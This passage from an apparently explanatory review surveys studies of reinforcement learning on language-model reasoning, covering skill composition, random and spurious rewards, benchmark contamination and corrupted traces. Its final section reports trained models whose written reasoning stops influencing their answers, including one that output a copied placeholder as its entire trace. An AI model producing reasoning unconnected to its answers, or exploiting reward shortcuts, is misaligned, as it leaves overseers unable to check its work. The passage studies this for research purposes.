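The gain from RL also depended on the share of harder problems in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied this share in another set of runs, always applying GRPO to problems with 11 to 14 operations. RL gave the largest relative improvement when problems with 8 to 10 operations made up 20 per cent of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share of hard problems in pretraining, the final model performed better, but less of its performance came from RL.

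### How much a model must have seen of a new setting

In the same study, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether a model can apply what it learned from zoo problems to school problems. The pretraining data contained zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, but any school problems had only two operations. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of zoo and school problems, at all lengths. When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve the longer ones. At 1 per cent it did, even at 20 operations. They report gains in pass@128 of up to 60 per cent from such exposure.

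This supports the view that RLVR builds on what the model learned in pretraining. It also shows that the skills learned in pretraining can be far simpler than those the model has after RLVR. Before GRPO, the model had never seen a school problem with more than two operations, and afterwards it could solve problems ten times as long.

The 1 per cent figure is specific to this setup. When the school problems in pretraining covered all lengths, 0.1 per cent was enough for substantial transfer, even if GRPO used only zoo problems. When pretraining had only two-operation school problems, at 1 per cent, transfer also depended on the GRPO mixture. There was little transfer when school problems made up 1 per cent or less of that mixture, but at 10 per cent, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about as much text as several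 hundred novels, all on one narrow subject.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared the structure of the correct school solutions with that of the zoo problems. Short solutions mostly repeated zoo structures, while long ones more often had new structures. These new structures are weaker evidence of invention than they may seem, because there are many more possible graphs with 15 operations than with 5. A long problem is therefore likely to have a new structure, which any correct solution has to follow.

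### Mid-training and rewards for steps

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on a narrower and better set of texts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and GRPO, using mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations in both stages. They count 6 units of computation for each token of ordinary training and 10 for each token in GRPO (2 to generate it, 2 to compare it with the reference model for the KL penalty, and 6 for the update). With six attempts per problem, each counted at 2,048 tokens, GRPO on 102,400 problems uses as much computation as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

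On problems with 11 to 14 operations, giving 20 per cent of the budget to GRPO produced the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the best share was 80 per cent, and mid-training plus GRPO had a reported lead of 10.8 per cent over GRPO alone. But at budgets of 8.4 billion tokens and more, GRPO alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems.

GRPO had better coverage than mid-training when it had enough compute and the problems were longer than those in training. This is surprising because mid-training uses worked solutions, as did the distillation that raised the whole pass@k curve in mathematics.

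They also tried rewarding the steps. Since the program has the correct graph, it can compute the share of steps that a trace gets right. The reward was a weighted average of this share and the usual 0 or 1 for the answer, and a weight of 0.8 on the steps worked well. A stricter version rewarded a correct answer only if every step was right. Rewarding steps raised pass@1 on the longer problems by 4 to 5 per cent and reduced structural errors such as missing steps. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the test of success used the same check on steps as the reward. Few real tasks come with a complete and correct graph of the solution, so the result is best read as an estimate of how much performance is lost by rewarding only the answer.

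### Learning to combine known functions

With longer chains of arithmetic, it is unclear whether the model learned to combine skills or only to write longer solutions. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues designed a task in which the model has to learn to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it or by removing repeated neighbouring letters, and gave them names like func_16 that don't reveal what they do. To remove the repeated letters from "tiheass" and then reverse the result, a model has to get "tiheas" first and then "saehit".

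Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given a function's definition, wrote traces that applied the function, and then trained on its correct traces with the definition deleted from the prompt. This success-filtered SFT made the model memorise what each of the 25 functions does. None of the roughly 116,000 traces combined two functions. In the second stage, the model trained without definitions, either on single functions or on pairs. The training pairs used only some of the functions, and the test problems combined the others.

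| Second stage | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near zero | near zero |
| RL on pairs | – | 64% | 27–30% | about 15% |
| Success-filtered SFT on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

After RL on single functions, the model applied one function correctly about 90 per cent of the time. If it could also combine functions, it should have solved about 81 per cent of the two-function problems, but it solved fewer than 25 per cent, so learning the individual functions was not enough. RL on pairs closed much of this gap and also improved performance on chains of three and four functions, which the model had not been trained on.

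The pass@k curves also go against the usual pattern. The trained model's lead over the starting model shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, but on problems with five it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Some of these problems were therefore beyond the starting model even by the standard of Yue and colleagues. Like ProRL, Yuan and colleagues attribute the earlier results to problems that the base models could already solve.

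To find out what had changed, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. Before RL on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for instance by applying one function and stopping, and more than 35 per cent misread the order. After RL, no answer ignored the combination, and the main error was applying a single function wrongly.

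This also suggests that RL may have restored an ability more than it created one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct must have been trained on a lot of program code with nested function calls. The first stage then trained it on tens of thousands of problems that each required applying exactly one function. That stage may have caused the tendency to stop after one function, and RL on pairs may have partly undone it. One could test this by giving the original Llama model the definitions in the prompt and checking whether it can produce the combined result.

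The skill also carried over to a different task, which a change of habit would still have to explain. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 − 14 + 18 = 99. Yuan and colleagues used RL to train a model on string problems only, after it had learned the basics of both the string task and Countdown by SFT. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent when the string problems included pairs of functions, and to about 20 per cent when they had only single functions. A model that had practised pairs but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Either a general tendency to finish all the parts of a problem or something closer to a skill of combining could produce this transfer, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish them.

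The poor result for success-filtered SFT is hard to interpret because it could have any of three causes. In this comparison, SFT trained on large batches of traces from a frozen model, ignored failed traces and used a learning rate 20 times as high.

### A failure to learn the same thing

Half a year later, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Select and Improve* and got the opposite result. They used arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers start again from 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols that change from problem to problem. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a known number. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

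Their main experiment concerns two ways of solving these problems. Working forwards suits evaluation, and working backwards suits inversion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on traces of one kind or a mixture of both, with 2 to 5 operations per problem, and then applied GRPO to problems with 6 to 9. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems before and after GRPO:

| Traces in SFT | Evaluation | Inversion |
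|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The model that had seen both methods learned within about 40 steps which one to use for which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it accounts for most of the gain in the last row. The rise from 38.9 to 96.0 is strategy improvement, where the model gets better at a method it already has. Strategy improvement happened only when the RL problems were harder than those in SFT. No model trained on one method discovered the other. These results closely fit the same-shaping account, although the rise to 96.0 is a large change to attribute to refinement.

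The composition experiment chained several such problems, so that the answer to one part appears as a quantity in the next. One model's SFT data included two-part problems, while the other's contained only single problems of each kind. Both models were then trained with GRPO on problems with three to five parts. The first improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all, even though it had learned the skills each part required. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend composition but "does not learn composition from scratch", and they note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

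### Explaining the conflict

The two experiments differ in almost every detail:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Task | Nested string functions | Chained problems in arithmetic modulo 11 |
| SFT before RL | About 116,000 traces, twice each | 2,048 traces, up to 20 times each |
| Composed examples in SFT | None | None in the run that failed |
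| Problems for RL | 50,000 with two functions | 1,024 with three to five parts |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| KL penalty | None | 0.05 |

The length of the problems used in RL looks like the most important difference. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, the shortest possible combination, and their model could already solve many of these given enough attempts. The model that failed in *Select and Improve* went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three parts. Learning also stalled when Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained on problems with 17 to 20 operations. Repeating the *Select and Improve* experiment with two-part problems at the start of RL would test this explanation.

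The chance of guessing the right answer also differs between the tasks. Arithmetic modulo 11 has only 11 possible answers, so a guess is right 9 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent of groups of eight guesses contain at least one success. GRPO would then reinforce whatever those lucky traces contained. The table of strategies probably shows an example of this. The model that knew only the forward method scored 10.7 per cent on inversion, barely better than guessing, and 11.0 per cent after GRPO. In the string task, a guess is almost never right, so a reward nearly always means that the model applied both functions.

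Size and prior knowledge may matter too. The larger Llama model had probably seen nested functions many thousands of times in program code, and the notation shows which function to apply first. If that counts as prior experience of composition, the two studies agree more than they seem to, because Yuan and colleagues' model had seen composed examples earlier and in another form. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. It reuses 24 of the string functions, adds 10 ways of passing inputs to them, which the model must learn separately, and varies whether SFT and RL each contain single pieces or whole combinations.

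The remaining evidence is divided. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that had to write programs from a fixed set of basic operations. They report that SFT installs the ability to compose and that RL maintains it without adding any depth. A handful of SFT examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts achieved nothing. This makes it harder to attribute the failure in *Select and Improve* to a small model. By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that RL did build new procedures out of basic ones and reused them, but only when pretraining had already organised the basic operations into procedures of some kind. Exposure to the operations alone was not enough.

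The studies therefore agree more about what RL needs than their titles suggest. RL can lengthen and strengthen combinations when the starting model sometimes produces a short one through correct reasoning. No study here shows RL producing combinations in a model that never made any, and such a result would be surprising given how GRPO works.

### Training on separate skills and on whole problems

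There is much more consistent evidence that practising skills separately does little for problems that combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on two skills with mathematics problems built from templates. They left out every problem that needed both skills, then tested the models on such problems. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69 per cent, but the models almost always failed when a solution had to combine them. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own training run on single functions failed in the same way.

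*OMEGA* also has problems that look like the training problems but need a different approach, as when someone who has always added numbers one by one has to sum the first million whole numbers. RL improved accuracy on the familiar versions but left it near zero on most of these. Rewarding the model for combining skills would not obviously help here, because it lacks the method it needs. A later study by several of the same researchers, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), found the same limit in programming. The study asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write simulations that combined features it had only seen separately, such as a rotating box and a moving one. After RL, the model passed all the tests on 60 to 70 per cent of them, compared with almost none before. On simulations with a new kind of motion, such as a perfectly periodic path, its success rate stayed near zero. The researchers attribute the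 better result on combinations to the nature of code, because a programmer can often join two modules without inventing a new step of reasoning.

The most systematic comparison dates from September 2026. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one. One model practised single operations, and another practised sequences of them in which each operation acts on the result of the one before. Both had the same number of GRPO steps, on problems of length 5 to 10, and the tests went up to length 30. Training on sequences improved the sequences and generally preserved or improved the single operations. Training on single operations often improved those but did not reliably help with sequences. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the difference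 grew as the structure became more complicated:

- When every operation was an insertion, training on single operations gave a small gain on sequences.
- When insertions and deletions alternated at random, it gave little or none. The same held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.
- When the model had to compute several branches and merge the results, all models were nearly perfect on the single operations. The one trained on single operations nevertheless fell quickly to almost zero on whole problems, as the original model did.

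Training on sequences gives the model more practice in the same number of training steps than training on single-operation problems, because each sequence contains several operations. That might explain part of the gap in the simpler cases, but it can't explain the gap in the last case, where the model had nothing left to learn about single operations.

He and colleagues also derive a bound that explains the asymmetry. If ε is the error rate on single operations in training and T is the number of operations in a sequence, the chance of failing the sequence is at most C × ε, where C measures how poorly the training data cover the situations that arise within sequences. In practice C is at least T, so with 20 operations and an error rate of 1 per cent, the best the bound can guarantee is a failure rate of at most 20 per cent. If one situation makes up 10 per cent of the steps in a sequence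 but only 1 per cent of the training data, C is at least 20 × 0.10/0.01 = 200. The bound then exceeds 1, so the 1 per cent error rate on single operations guarantees nothing about the sequence. Errors do not accumulate in this way in the other direction, from sequences to single operations. If a wrong first step always ruins the sequence, a model that fails 5 per cent of sequences gets at most 5 per cent of first steps wrong.

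He and colleagues used no SFT on composed examples in these experiments, yet RL on sequences worked. This fits Yuan and colleagues' results better than those of *Select and Improve*, though here too an instruction-tuned model may have seen such exercises before. Training on sequences helped only modestly on tasks that needed further skills, such as handling several dimensions. Their test on practical tool use agrees with their other results, but it required several calls in parallel, so the model did not have to pass a result from one call to the next.

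Composed training helps in ordinary mathematics as well. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, joined existing problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second, and tested the trained models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after RL on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. Since RL on the original problems already gave 40 per cent or more, these results show greater reliability but are little evidence that the models can solve problems that were previously out of reach.

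The shape of a reasoning chain matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The expression (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) has a balanced tree, while 5 − (4 − (3 − 2)) leans to the right. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and could also produce tree shapes they had not practised. Success on new shapes is better evidence of recombination than success on longer problems alone. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and trees that lean to the right remained difficult even at the same depth. They seem to have learned something more piecemeal than a general rule for combining any two results, since under such a rule the direction in which a tree leans should hardly matter.

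### What carries over to large models

The results with five string functions refute the general claim that RLVR can never train a model to solve problems that its starting model fails to solve in a thousand attempts. It is much harder to draw conclusions about o1 or DeepSeek-R1 from these results, for several reasons.

The fully controlled models are tiny and narrow. When a model has read only word problems with at most ten operations, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar problems is clear. A model trained on much of the internet has no such boundary, because it may have seen a 30-step proof about one topic and nothing beyond three steps about another, and a single benchmark problem can involve both topics. Developers therefore have to estimate the "edge of competence" from success rates, but a low success rate may come from a missing fact, a long calculation or an awkwardly worded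 question. There is also no reason to expect thresholds such as 1 per cent exposure to stay the same when the model is thousands of times larger and its other training data can supply part of what is missing.

The studies that start from Llama or Qwen use more realistic models but have less control over what the model has already learned. Made-up names hide what a function does, and shuffled symbols prevent the model from using memorised sums. But the model may already have learned to follow a procedure, nest one call in another or carry a result forward, and the dispute over composition is about those abilities.

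The problems with strings or data structures are also easier in an important way, because they all specify which operations to perform, and in what order or with what dependencies, so the difficulty is in carrying them out. In a hard mathematics problem, most of the work may be finding which operations to use. Countdown requires some search of this kind, but only over four arithmetic operations. RL achieved almost nothing on the artificial problems that came closest to needing a new idea, which were those in *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*. The models tested on them were small by current standards, so that failure doesn't establish a limit for large models either.

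Success on an artificial task doesn't show how often the same thing happens in practice. Developers of large models choose their training problems from what is available. If the base model can already solve most of those problems, most updates will only sharpen existing abilities, as Chen and colleagues argue for mathematics. To find out how much of a large model's training extends what it can do, one would have to sort the training problems by how well the base model solved them and measure the gains for each group.

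## Experiments that weaken or corrupt the training signal

A more direct way to test what training adds is to corrupt part of the training signal and measure how much of the gain remains. Random rewards or false steps should destroy the gain if training teaches a model to reason by supervising its steps, but much of the gain should survive if training mainly brings out habits the model already had. A surviving gain shows only that the corrupted information wasn't necessary for that gain. The intact signal may still teach something that the benchmark doesn't measure.

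### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps under five rewards. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
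| The most common earlier answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the box that the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss, which carries no information about correctness, produced almost three quarters of the accuracy gain from true rewards. The probability of reward made little difference. Rewarding 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent of traces at random eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points, and only a reward that was always zero had no effect.

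The effect depends heavily on the model. Two versions of OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with true rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong ones. To explain the difference, Shao and colleagues examined what the models did before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9 per cent of these solutions right, compared with 28.0 per cent of those in ordinary language. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 95 per cent.

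If every solution had used code, with the same 60.9 per cent accuracy, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, because that model did not already tend to solve problems with code. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, wrote code in 92 per cent of its solutions but did better without it, and nearly all of its gain came from problems where it switched from code to ordinary language. In both Qwen models, training mostly selected the better of two methods they already used, similar to the strategy selection that Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed in their artificial task.

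True rewards first increased the use of code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but later reduced it as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing the word "python", the format reward no longer helped this model, but the true reward still did.

Code can't be the whole explanation, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never writes code. Rewards based on the most common answer may also stop working in longer runs. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), performance improved at first and then fell quickly, as training reinforced the model's own mistakes and the labels became less accurate. Hiding the wrong labels stabilised performance.

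### How a coin toss can change a model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so in the first update on a batch of traces, a random reward pushes each token's probability up as often as down. Developers usually make several updates per batch, and clipping biases the later ones. With ε at 0.2, clipping stops the upward push on a token whose probability has risen by more than a fifth, but a negative advantage still pushes it back down. A token whose probability has fallen by more than a fifth gets only upward pushes.

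For a token that started with a probability of 0.5, these corrections apply above 0.6 and below 0.4, and they roughly cancel out. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper correction would apply only above 1.02, which a probability can't reach, so only decreases are corrected. As a result, tokens that were already likely become more likely on average. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, using a derivation by Shao and colleagues.

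In Shao and colleagues' experiments, runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain within 650 steps, and their results varied widely with the random seed. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping bias as the main explanation for the gain. On this view, random rewards sharpen the model because the direction of change comes entirely from its existing probabilities, which helps only if the behaviors it already favors are good ones.

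The explanation is still disputed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, other researchers argue that the bias is too small to provide a signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the prompt a larger role. When an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on sequences of random tokens instead of real problems, the effect depended on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Its explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

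### Benchmark problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler reason for the difference between Qwen and Llama, which is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. They gave each model the first 60 per cent of a problem's text and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated problems. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem.

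This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the pretraining data. It doesn't by itself show that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each length. Since the answers were long decimals, which a model almost never gets exactly right, they gave partial credit:

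r = 1 − 0.5 × min( |a − b|, 1 ) − 0.5 × min( |a − b| / |b|, 1 )

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true one. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If the true value is 8,586, an answer off by 0.5 earns about 0.75 and one off by 100 earns about 0.49.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best score from 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that only correct rewards improve performance when the model can't have memorised the problems, and that contamination explains the gains from other rewards.

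The first conclusion is well supported for this task, but the experiment changed other things besides contamination. An arithmetic expression leaves no choice of method, so a model has less to gain from switching to a better habit. The reward was also graded instead of 0 or 1. A fairer comparison would use new competition problems. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which is newer than all their models, come close to this. On AIME 2025, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while on AIME 2024 random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. This difference is consistent with contamination, although each set has only 30 problems.

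Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that training with spurious rewards activates a shortcut in the network's middle layers, which retrieves memorised answers without working them out. In their most useful test for the dispute, they trained a detector for signs of leaked problems and weakened the suspected shortcut only where the detector fired. Among 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, the detector fired on 79, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores there stayed the same.

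The intervention shows that some of the gain depends on this part of the network, and that the dependence is specific to MATH-500. But the model still solved 109 of the 128 problems that had gone from wrong to right. It may have solved some of those from memory stored elsewhere, as Yan and colleagues suspect, or in another way. For most of their analysis, Yan and colleagues also treated every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. One of their two main "contaminated" benchmarks was Minerva, but Wu and colleagues found that the same model, given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, could complete fewer than 1 per cent of the Minerva problems.

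Yan and colleagues suggest that the small gain on LiveMathBench came instead from the model learning to lay out its solutions better, because the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

Contamination and elicitation are compatible. Memorised solutions are already in the model, and training can make it retrieve them more reliably, though this kind of sharpening is unhelpful. Because of contamination, a higher score on MATH-500 is not evidence of better reasoning, at least for Qwen models.

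### One training problem and the format of the answer

Another way to weaken the signal is to shrink it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single problem:

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
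| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

One problem used this way asks for the wind speed, given the wind's pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8. The untrained model usually got all the earlier steps right. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 per cent of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3 per cent. Training therefore rewarded the less accurate answer, but still produced a large improvement on other problems.

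The model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from this problem. But it got a lot of training, because each step used 1,024 traces, with eight attempts at each of 128 copies of the problem. It mastered the problem within 100 steps, and its test scores kept rising after that. After about 1,400 steps, its traces for the training problem became unreadable text in several languages mixed with the correct calculation, while its solutions to test problems remained normal. Almost any problem worked as the training example, except those the model hardly ever solved, as one would expect from GRPO. A bonus for varied output, with no reward for answers, raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points.

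Much of such a gain may come from corrected formatting, since wrong formatting lowers base models' pass@1 scores. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to this correction, both for some of the single problems and for the full training set. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a reward for format alone matched a reward for correctness over the first 15 steps and accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement in that phase. After that, the format reward added almost nothing, even over 100 steps, while the correctness reward kept helping.

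The starting score is also easy to underestimate. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. The paper describes such a prompt as placeholder text like that used by designers to fill a page. Training with random rewards had added 21.4 points. Wu and colleagues found that leaving out Qwen's official chat template brought the untrained model close to the level that training seemed to have reached. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same problem in an essay on several reinforcement-learning papers, arguing that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

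Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of format by grading the same outputs twice. The first method used grading programs from public code, most of which look mainly in the answer box. The second accepted an answer stated anywhere in a recognisable form. On general multiple-choice tests, four 7B models trained on mathematics gained an average of 22.5 points by the first method and 4.0 by the second, so 82 per cent of the apparent gain came from format.

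Lyu's result doesn't extend to every gain. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the base models already put nearly all their readable answers in the box, and the programs that read only the box showed almost no gain from format. The same was true of a 32B model on the multiple-choice tests. How much format matters depends on the model, the prompt and the grader, so there is good reason to include a run with spurious rewards as a control, as *Spurious Rewards* advises.

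### Training on damaged traces

In the experiments so far, researchers corrupted the reward. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written traces, they can corrupt the reasoning steps instead, because every token in a trace is a training target.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long traces from a stronger reasoning model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 40 points to 56.7 per cent. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers gave an accuracy only 3.2 points lower than training on correct ones. Removing words typical of reflection also had little effect, but shuffling or deleting steps greatly reduced accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its individual steps.

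This fits the view that SFT teaches a model a way of working that uses skills it already has. But a long trace with a wrong answer may contain only one or two mistakes among hundreds of sound steps, so most of the supervision is still correct. The order of the steps is also part of the content, because each step has to follow from the ones before it. The experiment therefore shows only that SFT still works when individual steps contain errors, not that content hardly matters.

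Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University went further in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes, with traces that recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. Models trained on correct traces did better than models trained on solutions alone, but often reached a correct route after an invalid trace. The group then paired each maze with an unrelated trace. Performance stayed about the same, and in some tests on unfamiliar mazes it improved.

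Elicitation can't explain this result in the usual way, because a model trained from scratch has no habits from pretraining to bring out. Writing a trace helped even when the trace carried no information about the maze. Extra computation may explain this, although in the experiment cited earlier a row of dots as long as a solution did not help. The result also concerns one narrow task, and the cups example shows that on other tasks a model has to write down real intermediate results.

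Two studies kept the traces intact and reduced their number. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions and on a great deal of mathematics. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned it on 817 carefully chosen problems with detailed solutions, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 problems with traces from a Gemini model. They report a rise from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent on the same test, and 56.7 per cent when they made the model continue past the point where it would have stopped. The two starting scores for the same model differ by ten points, which is a quarter of LIMO's gain.

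Ye and colleagues infer that pretraining had already supplied the knowledge, and that a few good examples show the model how to use it. It is hard to see how 817 solutions could teach competition mathematics to a model that lacked it. Measuring the shortest program that adapts a model to a task makes the same idea more precise. The choice of examples also mattered. In *s1*, training on 1,000 randomly chosen problems gave 36.7 per cent, while training on the full pool of 59,000 gave 53.3. Both studies used SFT on polished solutions, so they show how little supervision can be enough, but not whether RLVR would have found the same way of working.

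### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

If the reasoning steps can be wrong or irrelevant without hurting performance much, the model may not be using them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first measure, causal importance, cuts the trace off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. It then compares the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full trace, and averages the difference over all the cuts. The difference is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing any steps and never changes it, the score is zero because the trace had no effect on that probability. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half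 of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the score is about 0.27, with logarithms to base 2.

The second measure, sufficiency, measures whether an outsider could follow the trace. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the trace and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from what was left, once with the question and once without. They counted the trace as sufficient if the two answers agreed.

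Researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks, including puzzles, matrix operations and geometry, one task at a time. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model finished training with "reasoning process here" as its entire trace, a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

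A low score for causal importance could also mean that the model reasons usefully in the first few lines and then adds filler. To check, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where both measures were low, the direct-answer models scored about 5 points higher on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the models with traces scored 18 points higher. Training therefore improved accuracy on the first group of tasks in ways that had little to do with written reasoning.

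The result differs on problems hard enough to need steps. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Likewise, among the 40 tasks, the measures rose reliably only where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and added a short stage of SFT before GRPO. The examples were traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers:

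| Traces in SFT | Causal importance after GRPO | Sufficiency after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30 per cent without SFT, but reached between 50 and 63 per cent after SFT on the larger sets of traces. GRPO alone had not produced these behaviours, but it strengthened them once SFT had made them likely. The same-shaping account predicts this for RLVR, and the result also supports the exemption for traces from a stronger model.

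Adding either measure to the reward made the traces more useful and easier to check, without any expert examples. Accuracy stayed about the same, so on these tasks the model could reach the same answers with or without meaningful steps. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports a related problem on two scheduling and sequence tasks, where scores rose, but often because training had reinforced superficial rules of thumb.

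### What an outcome reward does to a step

These results make "shaping applied to intermediate steps" a misleading description of RLVR. An outcome reward pushes all the steps of a trace in the same direction, whether they are right or wrong, while the phrase suggests that each step is marked as good or bad.

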